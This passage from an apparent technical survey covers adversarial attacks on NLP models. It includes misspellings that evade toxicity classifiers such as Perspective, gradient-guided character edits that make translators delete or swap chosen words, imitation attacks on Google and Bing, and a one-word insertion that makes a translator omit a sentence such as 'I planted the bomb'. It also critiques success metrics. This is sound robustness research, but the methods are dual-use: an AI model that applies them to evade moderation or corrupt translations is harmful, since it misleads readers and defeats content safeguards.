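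Le and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa models that they had trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. These are subword models, so HotFlip's character scores don't apply to them. The attack changed the label of 71% to 93% of the abusive texts that the model had recognised, depending on the model and the task. We can't use these rates to rank the attack against HotFlip, because the models, tasks and edits were different, but they show that an attack can achieve a high success rate with no gradient and a short list of plausible edits.

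An attacker who sees neither gradients nor probabilities has to guess which words matter. This is easy for insults. The "idiiot" example comes from *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), whose attack consisted of simple misspellings and added dots or spaces. Guessing is harder for news topics because a story usually contains many words that point to its subject. A stand-in model can help identify the important words, even if the best letters for one model are not the best for another.

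Ye and colleagues used a stand-in this way to build a test set. They trained their own BERT classifier, removed each word of a comment in turn to see how much the output changed, and replaced the most important word with a misspelling that people had used online. Crowd workers then compared each result with the original and kept 1,339 sentences. Perspective had become resistant to most of the older published attacks, but they found that these human misspellings could still mislead it.

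## Removing or replacing a chosen word in a translation

BLEU gives "fish bicycle" and "attack them" the same score as translations of "good morning", but a reader is likely to believe only the second. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore gave their attacker three goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only tries to make the translation worse. In a controlled attack, the attacker tries to remove one chosen word and leave the rest alone. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to replace one chosen word with another.

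### The translators and how they pick words

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their translators on TED talk transcripts, using 235,000 sentence pairs for French to English, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech. They had about 1,100 test sentences for each language. On clean text, the three systems reached BLEU scores of 37.5, 31.8 and 26.4 respectively, competitive with the entries in a 2016 translation contest that used the same talks.

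At each position, the decoder assigns a probability to every word on its fixed list of English words, based on the source text and the words already written. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word each time. Beam decoding keeps several unfinished translations as it goes and outputs the one with the highest total probability at the end. Suppose that after "and a", the decoder gives "therapist" 50% and "psychopath" 40%. Greedy decoding takes "therapist". But if the best continuation has a probability of 60% after "therapist" and 90% after "psychopath", the totals are 30% and 36%, and beam decoding chooses "psychopath".

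The decoding method matters to an attacker who wants to change one particular word. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each position, so an edit that makes another word more probable there will replace the original. Under beam decoding, the result also depends on the other candidate translations in the beam. The attacker would need a decoder that lets gradients flow through all of those candidates, which takes more computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore computed every gradient with greedy decoding. They also used greedy decoding for the attacked translator when they compared attackers.

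The attacker's gradients thus matched the attacked system exactly, but would not exactly match a translator that used beam decoding. The mismatch hardly matters for untargeted attacks. Edits computed with greedy decoding still cut the German BLEU score from 31.8 to 5.5 when the translator used a beam of width 4. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not report testing attacks on a chosen word against beam decoding, although an exact gradient matters more for those attacks.

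### Untargeted attacks, where random edits do almost as well

The untargeted test used the one-shot attack, which edits every word once, with only one kind of edit in each run. The black-box attacker made the same kind of edit in every word at random. These are the resulting BLEU scores, where lower means more damage:

| Edit | French: gradient | French: random | German: gradient | German: random | Czech: gradient | Czech: random |
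|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

Random swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen ones in German and Czech. The gradient helped most with flips. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this by noting that a six-letter word allows only five swaps but hundreds of flips, so a random flip is much less likely to be among the most damaging. That makes sense, but it doesn't explain why random insertions came so close to chosen ones in French and German, since an insertion also involves a choice of letter.

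A simpler reason for the small gaps is that one edit in every word is already a very heavy attack on these translators. Random edits alone lower the score from above 30 to about 5, so a cleverer attacker can't lower it much further.

In his dissertation, Ebrahimi also tested a milder, untargeted attack on translation between English and German. The attacker compared each new translation with the human reference and stopped once BLEU had fallen by a set amount. This rule was needed because a changed translation can also be a better one. The attack lowered the score by one point on 90% of the texts while changing fewer than 3% of the characters, and 60% of the successful attacks used a single edit. Random edits also succeeded often, although they hardly ever fooled the news classifier.

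Some of these untargeted attacks produced dangerous errors by chance. Changing "Millionen" to "Millioden" turned a compensation scheme of 350 million into one of 350 billion. Changing "mein Land" (my country) to "meiLn Land" produced the translation "I wanted to fight for Chile". Other edits produced only nonsense, such as a newly bought "pot" instead of a book. An attacker who only maximises the total loss cannot choose to cause a dangerous error rather than nonsense.

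Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the damage from untargeted attacks is a poor way to compare attackers when a translation system breaks this easily, so they proposed attacks with specific goals instead.

### Two losses for one chosen word

The untargeted loss adds up the losses of all the words in the translation:

$$J(x,y) = \sum_i J(x,y_i), \qquad J(x,y_i) = -\ln p(y_i).$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the word at position $i$, after the words before it. For a controlled attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues keep only the term for the chosen word $y_t$ and make it as large as possible:

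$$\text{controlled:}\quad \max\ J(x, y_t).$$

If the decoder gives "therapist" a probability of 60%, this loss is 0.51. If an edit lowers the probability to 10%, the loss rises to 2.30, and some other word is probably now the most likely. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that someone might use this attack to protect privacy, by making a name hard to translate, or to corrupt a message by removing words like "not", "joked" or "kidding".

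For a targeted attack, they replace the chosen word by the new word $y_{t'}$ and put a minus sign in front:

$$\text{targeted:}\quad \max\ -J(x, y_{t'}).$$

The objective has a minus sign because the attacker wants to make the new word more probable, which means lowering its loss. If "psychopath" starts at a probability of 5%, its loss is 3.00 and the objective is −3.00. At 60%, the objective rises to −0.51. Since the attacker is still maximizing an objective, the scoring formulas for flips, insertions, deletions and swaps stay the same, except that they use the slopes of the new objective.

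The targeted objective doesn't mention "therapist", yet it works against that word too. Let $z_k$ be the decoder's raw score for word $k$, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The gradient of the targeted objective is then

$$-\nabla J(x,y_{t'}) = (1-p_{t'})\Big(\nabla z_{t'} - \sum_{k\neq t'} q_k \nabla z_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_{t'}}.$$

The first term in the large bracket favours edits that raise the new word's score. The sum favours edits that lower its competitors' scores, with each competitor weighted in proportion to its current probability. If "therapist" has a probability of 60% and "psychopath" has 5%, "therapist" gets a weight of 0.60/0.95, or 63%, so the sum mainly favours edits that lower the score of the word the attacker wants to replace.

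The single-word losses also avoid a ranking error of the untargeted loss, which is nearly flat for very probable words. When the loss contains only one word, the flatness multiplies every edit's score by the same factor, here $1-p_{t'}$, so it doesn't change their order.

Neither loss includes a term to keep the rest of the translation unchanged. Ebrahimi suggests that the rest often stays intact because attention ties each English word mainly to one or two source words, so damaging a single source word may affect only one part of the translation.

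### From "therapist" to "psychopath"

One of the German test sentences introduces Dr. Bob Childs as "Geigenbauer und Psychotherapeut", a violin maker and psychotherapist. The translator's clean output was already poor: "he's a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". The attacker wanted "psychopath" instead of "therapist". With the beam search that Ebrahimi and colleagues used for targeted attacks, the procedure is:

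1. Translate the original sentence with greedy decoding and find the position of "therapist".
2. Compute the loss of "psychopath" at that position, put a minus sign in front, and run the model backward.
3. Score every flip, insertion, deletion and swap in every source word. Discard edits that would produce a known word.
4. Keep the five best texts, ranked by true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit.
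5. Translate all five. Stop if "psychopath" has replaced "therapist", or if the edits have used up 20% of the characters. Otherwise, return to step 2 with each of the five texts.

The result was "Psy6hothearpeiut", which the translator rendered as "he's a brick maker and a psychopath". The attack flipped "c" to "6", swapped "r" and "a", and inserted an "i". The budget allowed 12 edits for this 64-character sentence. All three edits are in the source word for "therapist", which the attacker found using only the gradient, without a tool that matches German words to English ones. The translation of "Geigenbauer" (violin maker) also changed, from "wizard maker" to "brick maker", although the attack did not edit that word.

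Ebrahimi's dissertation has more examples in which the attacker aimed for the decoder's second choice:

| German word | After the edits | Translation before | Translation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Sysetm | system | scheme |
| nervös | nOrjvöss | nervous | nerdy |
| seltenes | zwelenems | rare | common |
| Lücke | Zrcke | gap | bridge |
| Feministin | FbeminisMin | feminist | ruin |

"Sysetm" is the easiest to read, and its mistranslation is nearly harmless, since "scheme" is close in meaning to "system". The worst change in meaning, from a "very rare" to a "very common" condition, required changing "seltenes" to "zwelenems", and a German reader would struggle to recover the original word. These are only five hand-picked cases, but they suggest that an attacker can't count on getting a readable source and a damaging mistranslation together. The edits also aren't always limited to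 one word. To get "nerdy", the attacker added a letter to "Veröffentlichung" (publication) as well.

For the controlled attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues show a sentence about a woman named Auguste who entered a medical institution in Frankfurt in 1901. Inserting two letters changed the name to "Afuiguste", and "Augustine" in the translation became "Rutgers". Even without the attack, the translation wrongly placed the event in France in 1931. The dissertation lists the same edited sentence again as a targeted attack, but there "Aususte" in the translation became "oyster". The two translations of the unedited sentence differ, so they presumably come from two training runs. If so, the same two letters removed the name in both, but the replacement word differed between runs.

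### How many edits and queries a controlled attack needs

Controlled attacks separated the attackers much more clearly than BLEU damage had. The gradient-guided attacker used a greedy search, again with a budget of 20% of the characters. The black-box attacker chose one of the four kinds of edit at random, applied it at random, and repeated this:

| Source language | Edits: gradient | Edits: random | Queries: gradient | Queries: random |
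|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The edit counts are averages over the attacks that removed the chosen word, regardless of how the rest of the translation changed. The query counts include failed attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't say whether the query counts are per sentence, but the counts are almost certainly totals for the whole test set. In German, 1,900 queries for about 1,100 sentences is fewer than two per sentence, which fits a greedy search that makes about two edits.

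The gradient-guided attacker needed about a quarter to a third as many edits, so much more of the source text stays readable. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the running times as comparable, because each gradient-guided step also needs a backward pass and has to sort the scores. The gradient-guided attacker also had a significantly higher success rate when they required the rest of the translation to stay close to the original, as measured by a ratio of BLEU scores.

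Random edits are a weak stand-in for a black-box attacker, as they were in the tests on classifiers. Such an attacker could do much better than random edits against a translation service that reveals its word probabilities.

### The second choice and the hundredth

An attacker can target any class of a four-class news classifier, but a translation model's vocabulary has 66,000 English words, and most are hopeless targets. Randomly chosen words would be a poor test of the attack, so Ebrahimi and colleagues set the difficulty by the decoder's ranking. In a second-most-likely attack, the new word is the decoder's second choice at the position of the old one. In a 100th-most-likely attack, it is the hundredth choice.

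Even for the second choice, the success rate in Ebrahimi's plots never exceeded 35% for French, 40% for German or 50% for Czech, however much damage to the rest of the translation he tolerated. The gradient-guided attacker still did significantly better than the random one. For the hundredth choice, the success rate was less than a tenth of the rate for the second.

A made-up example shows how different the two tasks are. Suppose the decoder gives its first choice a probability of 60%, its second 15% and its hundredth 0.02%. To match the first choice, the second choice's probability has to rise by a factor of 4 relative to the first's, and the hundredth's by a factor of 3,000. In raw scores, the gaps are $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ and $\ln 3000 \approx 8.0$. The hundredth choice also has to overtake 98 other words, and an edit that raises its score may raise some of theirs too.

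The gradient is less helpful here because its linear estimate becomes less reliable as the required change in scores grows. The second choice is often a plausible alternative, like "scheme" for "system", so damaging the source word can be enough to make the model choose it. A typical hundredth choice is unrelated to the original word. The only published success at this rank is the sentence about war quoted earlier, where the attack had to rewrite nearly all of "Wettbewerb" to change "competition" to "throwaway".

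### Replacing whole words instead of letters

Other researchers have mostly targeted chosen words in a translation by replacing whole words or tokens of the source, not letters. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) did this a few months before Ebrahimi and colleagues published their translation attacks. Cheng, Yi and colleagues let the attacker's keyword appear anywhere in the translation. Their motivating example is a German sentence about a policeman and protesters, in which changing "hilft" ("helps") to "verhaftet" ("arrests") would have him arrest them instead of helping them.

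Write $z_i^{(y)}$ for the decoder's raw score for word $y$ at position $i$, and $k$ for the keyword. The attacker minimises

$$L = \min_i\ \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{y\neq k} z_i^{(y)} - z_i^{(k)}\Big\}.$$

The difference on the right measures how far the keyword's score is below that of the highest-scoring other word at position $i$. The minimum over $i$ selects the position where this difference is smallest. Once the keyword leads by $\epsilon$, the loss stops falling, so the attacker has no reason to change the sentence further. With several keywords, Cheng and colleagues block each position that a keyword has already taken, so that the attack doesn't try to put two keywords in the same position.

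To find the replacements, they shifted the vectors of all source words by gradient descent, with a penalty that leaves most words exactly as they were, and moved each changed vector to that of a real word. On 500 English image captions, averaging 11.5 words, they attacked an LSTM translator into German:

| Keywords required | Success rate (all keywords appear) | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 |
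| 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Getting three keywords into the translation required changing almost half the caption. In one example, the attacker wanted "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) in the translation of a caption about two men in swim trunks, and replaced three words with "dog Leon comes". The English now contains a dog, so "Hund" is a correct translation, and counting such cases as successes inflates the success rates.

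Cheng and colleagues still needed the translator's parameters. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, avoided this requirement for the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained their own models on the German translations. The imitations came within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the training data could cost as little as $10.

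They then attacked the imitations and tried the resulting inputs on the real services. Their "targeted flips" replace tokens rather than letters. As in Ebrahimi and colleagues' targeted attack, the loss is computed for the desired wrong token at the position of the correct one. The attacker uses the gradient to pick 50 candidate replacements at every position, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. Checking at least ten candidates was critical for strong results.

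The test used 200 news sentences. In each, the attacker tried to turn one German word into its opposite, without being allowed to put that opposite or its synonyms into the English text:

| Service | Success on the imitation | Tokens changed | Share of those successes that also worked on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23% |

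Multiplying the two rates shows that the attack worked on the real service for about 19% of all sentences with Google, 10% with Bing and 18% with Systran. These rates are far below those on the imitations, but an attacker can try many sentences and keep the ones that work. In a hand-picked example, someone writes that it's over 100°F and asks for help. Changing the number to 102 made Google translate the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. These results describe the services as they were in April 2020.

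Wallace and colleagues also tested an untargeted attack, in which the gradient-guided search did far more damage than random tokens. They searched for a phrase that ruins any translation when added to the end of the English text, and found the German word "Siehe" (see), repeated seven times. With this phrase added, Systran's translations had a BLEU score of 5.46 against its output without the phrase. Seven random tokens left the score at about 60. Because Systran coped well with random additions, a better attack could do much more damage. This supports the view that the near tie in the 2018 untargeted test came from the fragile translators and the large number of edits.

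### Letting the attacker choose the position

Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, also used the decoder's ranking but got a very different result. They attacked two subword translators, from English into French and German, on 1,000 news sentences each. In every round, their method finds the position where the keyword's score is closest to that of the top-ranked word, shifts the source vectors to make the keyword more probable there, and then replaces each vector with that of a real token. A second term in the objective keeps the new tokens similar in meaning to the old ones, as measured by a language model's embeddings.

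They ran Seq2Sick on the same sentences. An attack succeeded if the keyword appeared anywhere in the translation:

| Keyword | French: new method | French: Seq2Sick | German: new method | German: Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" (*guerre*, *Krieg*) | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
| 2nd-most-likely word | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| 10th-most-likely word | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
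| 100th-most-likely word | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

The success rate was above 75% in every test and was higher for the hundredth choice than for the second. Seq2Sick's rate fell by a few points between the two, far less than the tenfold drop of 2018. The attacker's greater freedom probably explains most of the difference. Ebrahimi and colleagues fixed the position and required the rest of the translation to stay intact, while Sadrizadeh and colleagues did neither. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues fixed the position, their attack's success rate dropped sharply. Replacing whole tokens also changes the source text much more than changing letters does.

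It's less clear why attacks should succeed more often with the hundredth choice than with the second. The method starts by requiring high similarity to the original sentence and relaxes that requirement whenever an attack fails. In French, the average similarity fell from 0.91 for the second choice to 0.84 for the hundredth, so the harder keywords needed larger changes to the source. Those larger changes explain how the method kept up its success rate, but they don't really explain why the rate rose.

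In one published example, an attack changed the translation of a phrase by editing a word elsewhere in the sentence. The source says that no money from a rescue package would go to "additional bureaucracy", and the attacker wanted "programme" in the French. Replacing "bureaucracy", at the end of the sentence, with the fragment "workforc" changed "plan de sauvetage", near the middle, to "programme de sauvetage". Seq2Sick got a similar result by replacing "package" with "Programs". Both "plan" and "programme" are reasonable translations of "package" here, so this second-most-likely attack did no more harm than "Sysetm" did.

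### Removing a word without touching it

In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) forbid any edit to the source word whose translation the attacker wants to remove, so the attacker can change only the words around it. Every translation of that word listed in a bilingual dictionary has to disappear from the output. An attacker trying to remove the translation of "Psychotherapeut" could not misspell it as "Psy6hothearpeiut" under this rule.

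Their method gives each of the other positions a weighted mixture of all tokens and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, much as Liu and colleagues did with subword pieces. Two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, are used to penalise clumsy text. In English-to-Chinese translation, the attack removed the translation of the chosen word in 83% of cases for an LSTM translator and 73% for a transformer, changing about 12% of the tokens. Wallace and colleagues' targeted flips, adapted to the same rule, succeeded in about 34% of cases for each translator.

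*NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) makes a translator omit a whole sentence. The attacker inserts a single word between a harmless sentence and a second one, such as "I planted the bomb", so that the translator skips everything after the first sentence. To find this word, the attacker minimises the translator's loss on the harmless sentence's original translation. In each round, the attacker uses the gradient to choose 20 candidate words and a language model to pick the most natural one. The attack succeeded in more than half of all cases on two kinds of translator. In one example, inserting the word "this" made the commercial service DeepL skip the second sentence.

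*Seq2Sick* and the two attacks of 2024 all work on words or tokens. The source text they produce contains few or no misspellings, so a spelling checker is less likely to flag it. But replacing a word changes the meaning more easily than damaging one letter does, so an evaluation of these attacks has to show that the edited sentence still means the same thing.

Sadrizadeh's group also extended the goal from changing a chosen word to changing the overall message. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes an attack that replaces source words until a classifier assigns the translation to a different class. Untargeted attacks lowered translation quality but were notably less successful at changing the class, which confirms on newer translators that a translation can score poorly without its message changing.

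### Adversarial inputs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on text has moved in two directions, neither of which involves choosing a wrong word. One is to attack commercial services using only the finished translation. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) treats translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels, one for each correct translation. Its untargeted attack on Baidu, Ali and Google Translate, from English into Chinese and French, cut BLEU by up to 64% of its original value.

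Attacks can also help build harder tests, which are needed because the best translators now get nearly identical scores on standard ones. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) ranks replacements by the gradient with respect to one-hot vectors, as HotFlip does, but replaces tokens rather than characters. The gradient comes from Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well translators will handle it, so the attack isn't tied to one translator. The search keeps a beam of 50 texts, uses the gradient to shortlist 200 replacements for each, and checks a random sample of the candidates with the true objective. This objective includes a grammar term because the search otherwise ends in nonsense.

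Three translators then translated 200 of the altered English texts into five languages. The translations' average score on xCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Asking a language model to write difficult texts lowered it only to 0.86. The altered text doesn't have to keep its original meaning, because anyone who uses it will judge the new translation on its own. For example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

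In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate search for each text by training a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite English so that translation models fail. The model produces several versions of each source text, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. A version scores well if two translation models do worse on it while its grammar, length and approximate meaning hold up. On texts from the 2025 translation contest, average quality into Italian fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on COMET, a related score, and the rewrites had fewer grammatical errors than the originals. Rewrites by the same model without this training left quality at 0.64. When training went on too long, the model came to rely on one trick, using the words "high high" 1,965 times.

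An attacker can control a translation's meaning more easily when the input is speech rather than text, because a sound wave, like a pixel but unlike a letter, can be changed in small steps that follow the gradient. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) aims to make a speech translator output a sentence with a meaning the attacker chooses, for example in automatic video subtitles or through a loudspeaker at a conference.

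## Judging whether a targeted translation attack succeeded

A translation can omit the word an attacker chose but also turn into gibberish. It can also correctly omit the word because the edited source no longer contains it. Success rates for attacks on a chosen word depend heavily on how researchers count these cases.

### The BLEU ratio

To rule out gibberish, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the attacked translation with an ideal one. Let $T$ be the translator's output for the clean sentence and $T_{adv}$ its output after the attack. The ideal result $T_p$ is $T$ with only the chosen word changed. In a controlled attack, the marker UNK (for "unknown") takes that word's place, and in a targeted attack the attacker's new word does. The attack succeeds if

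$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha.$$

Both scores use the clean output $T$ as the reference, so the test needs no human translation. With a higher $\alpha$, more of the sentence must be preserved. Ebrahimi and colleagues plot the success rate, measured as a share of all test sentences, over a range of thresholds.

Suppose the clean output is "he works as a therapist in a small town" and the attacker wants to remove "therapist". Even the ideal result can't reach a BLEU score of 1, because the changed word also breaks the word sequences around it. Eight of the nine words still match, as do six of the eight pairs, four of the seven triples and two of the six runs of four:

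$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.60.$$

Dividing by 0.60 gives these ratios:

| Attacked translation | "therapist" gone? | BLEU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| he works as a baker in a small town | yes | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| he works as a baker in a small village | yes | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| he works as a therapist in a small village | no | 0.86 | 1.45 |
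| he works as a therapist in a small town | no | 1.00 | 1.68 |

The "baker in a small village" row passes at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.8, which seems reasonable. But the last two rows pass at any threshold up to 1, even though they still contain "therapist". Read literally, the formula gives an attacker who does nothing a success rate of 100%. It also doesn't show whether a targeted attack produced the right word, because "baker" and "psychopath" are both absent from $T$ and so score the same.

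The formula therefore makes sense only with a separate check that the chosen word is gone and, in a targeted attack, that the new word has replaced it. Ebrahimi and colleagues almost certainly made such a check. They report edit counts for attacks that removed the word "regardless of the quality of the translation", so they must have checked for removal separately. Their success rates for the decoder's second choice also never exceeded 50%, even at lenient thresholds where the formula alone would count nearly every attack as a success.

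Even with that condition, the ratio measures how little else changed, not how much harm the attack did. In the sentence about war, "competition" became "throwaway planet" and "like it used to be" became "as it used to be". The published ratio is 0.70. It would be 0.75 with only the change from "like" to "as", and 0.94 with only the stray "planet". So a harmless synonym lowers the ratio about four times as much as a word that makes the sentence absurd.

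The ratio can penalise an improvement in the translation. One controlled attack changed "verdammt" (damn) to "öberdammt". The clean output ended "we're still fighting so much, so damn, so damn, so damn". The output after the attack has "we still fight for so much", which is closer to the German, before it also trails off. The attack's ratio is 0.52, so this showcase example would count as a failure at a threshold of 0.6.

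### When the new translation is correct

The ratio depends only on the translations. Wu and colleagues object that an attack may also change what the correct translation is. Seq2Sick did this when it added a dog to a caption to get "Hund" and, in Sadrizadeh and colleagues' test, when it wrote "Programs" into the English to get "programmes". An attack meant to remove a word can do the same. If the attacker deletes "working" from the source, a correct translation should also omit the Chinese for "working".

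To find out how common this is, Wu and colleagues ran several attacks on the 1,418 sentence pairs of an English-to-Chinese news test, with one target word per sentence and a transformer as the victim. They then checked the successes with a bilingual dictionary. If the goal was to make a word appear, they called a success invalid when the edited source contained a translation of that word and the original did not. If the goal was to remove a word, they called it invalid when the original source contained a translation of the word and the edited source had none. The last column below multiplies out what remains:

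| Goal | Attack | Counted as successes | Share of these that is invalid | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a word appear | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 15% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler, guided by gradients | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement of 30% of tokens | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19% |

Random replacement had a higher raw success rate than Targeted Flips, so that rate is a poor measure of how good an attack is in this setting. The dictionary check is approximate. It wrongly rejects an attack that swaps the source word for an unlisted synonym, because the old translation was still correct and should have stayed. It also misses related words that the dictionary doesn't connect.

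Targeted Flips is Wallace and colleagues' method, but they used it to turn a word into its opposite, so the 67.71% figure doesn't apply to their own results. They did let the attacker edit the word whose translation was under attack. In their temperature example, the attack changes 100°F to 102°F, and Google mistranslates that same number as 22°C, which is wrong for both temperatures. An edit to the source word is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't always make the attack invalid.

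Wu and colleagues address this problem with the stricter rule described earlier, which forbids edits to the target word. They require every dictionary translation of that word to disappear from the output because a changed context can make a different Chinese word the correct translation of "working". The edited sentence must also stay fluent and meaningful.

Under this rule, random replacement succeeded against the transformer in only 10.6% of cases, TextFooler in 32.8% and Targeted Flips in 34.5%. The rate for Targeted Flips is more than double the 15% left after filtering. The difference may partly reflect the somewhat different sentences and target words used in the two tests, but it also arises because an attack that is allowed to edit the target word will often do so and stop, without looking for other edits that could work. Discarding invalid examples afterwards can therefore underrate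 an attack, so it is better to rerun it under the stricter rule.

The rule protects the target word better than the sentence's meaning. People rated 100 successful texts from each of four attacks. Depending on the attack, they judged only 21% to 34% fully meaningful and 6% to 16% meaningless, with the rest in between.

### Do the published misspellings pass?

All the published 2018 examples that target a chosen word break Wu and colleagues' rule, because the attacker edited the word whose translation was supposed to change. Wu and colleagues group these attacks with Targeted Flips but did not test them.

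Ebrahimi's reply that readers can infer the meaning of misspelled text is good only if they can still recognise the original word. "Programs" has a correct translation of its own, but "öberdammt" has none, so a reader who recognises "verdammt" in it will expect the translation of "verdammt".

No reader study covers these examples, so the judgements below rest on the spelling and the context alone:

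| Edited word | Original | Would a German reader recover it? | New output | Valid attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FbeminisMin | Feministin (feminist) | Almost certainly | ruin | Yes |
| öberdammt | verdammt (damn) | Very probably | swear word missing | Yes, but little is lost |
| Psy6hothearpeiut | Psychotherapeut | Probably | psychopath | Yes |
| Afuiguste | Auguste | Not reliably | Rutgers | Partly |
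| Zrcke | Lücke (gap) | Doubtful | bridge | Doubtful |
| erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt | Wettbewerb (competition) | No | throwaway planet | No |

"FbeminisMin" is the best of these examples. It makes two edits to a long word and leaves the rest of the English unchanged, and nobody would translate it as "ruin".

The name is harder to judge because a reader can't be sure that "Afuiguste" is a misspelling, and a careful translator would copy it. A correct translation would then also lack "Augustine", and the attack would count as a success. In this case, the translator wrote "Rutgers", which is wrong for either spelling.

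"Zrcke" is two edits from both "Lücke" (gap) and "Brücke" (bridge), so the spelling supports the translator's "bridge" as well as the correct "gap", although the context may favour "gap". "Zecke" (tick) is closer than either. By contrast, "Millioden", from one of Ebrahimi's untargeted attacks, is one edit from "Millionen" (million) and two from "Milliarden" (billion), so the translator's "billion" is a real error. A tester can automatically check whether the original word is the nearest real word to the edited one.

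"erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" has no correct translation to compare the output with. The example shows that the translator outputs ordinary English words for a meaningless string. That is a weakness, but it isn't evidence that a typo can make the translator mistranslate "Wettbewerb".

Measuring legibility would be better than guessing at it. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) notes that researchers usually judge it by intuition. The paper describes models, trained on human ratings, that pick the more legible of two altered strings with 86% accuracy. These ratings cover look-alike characters, such as "εrgo" for "ergo", so inserted and deleted letters would need separate ratings.

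### Meaning kept in the source and lost in the translation

Michel and colleagues combine both sides in one criterion. An adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. They score the similarity of the edited source to the original, $s_{src}$, from 0 to 1. On the target side, they compare the clean output $y_M$ and the attacked output $\hat y_M$ with a human reference $y$ and take the relative drop:

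$$d_{tgt} = \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat y_M)}{s(y, y_M)},$$

or zero if the score did not drop. The attack succeeds if $s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1$, which means that the translation has lost a larger share of its score than the source has.

In the test described earlier, the sum for the French LSTM with a fixed word list averaged 1.10 for letter swaps, just under 1.00 for unrestricted word replacement, and 0.93 for replacement only by close neighbours in the model's embedding space. Of the three methods, only letter swaps consistently exceeded 1 across languages and models.

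An overall score can be misleading when an attack targets a single word. One of Michel and colleagues' failed attacks changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The output went from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969.", and the measured drop in score was zero. But the month is gone from the translation, and any French reader would recognise "Jiullet", so a controlled attack on "July" would have met its goal. Michel and colleagues therefore suggest changing the scores for keyword attacks. The target score would also reflect whether the keyword appears in the translation, and the source score whether its equivalent is absent from the source. Getting "programmes" by writing "Programs" would then count against the attack in the source score.

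The similarity scores match human judgment only roughly. Michel and colleagues had people rate 1,200 pairs of English sentences and 900 pairs of French ones. For English, the ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with chrF and only 0.36 with BLEU, the measure behind the 2018 ratio. For French sentences with swapped letters, the correlation with chrF was 0.38. Researchers still use such measures. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* scored its attack on commercial translators by relative drops in BLEU and chrF and by an automatic similarity score.

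In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) drop the requirement that edits preserve meaning. They translate the edited sentence into the target language and back, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of error. Since the error could come from the model that translates back, they also make a round trip that starts in the target language to identify cases where the attacked translator is at fault. This suits attacks that replace words, because an edit that changes the meaning still counts as a success if the translator handles the new sentence badly.

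### Checking a reported success rate

- **What counted as success?** The chosen word may only have had to disappear, or a particular new word may have had to appear, either in its place or anywhere in the output. A synonym of the old word should not count.
- **Would a correct translation of the edited source also have counted?** If so, the rate is too high. Reading 50 successes next to their edited sources gives a first idea of how much.
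- **Could the attacker edit the source word itself?** If so, look for evidence that readers can still recover it, and that no other real word is as close.
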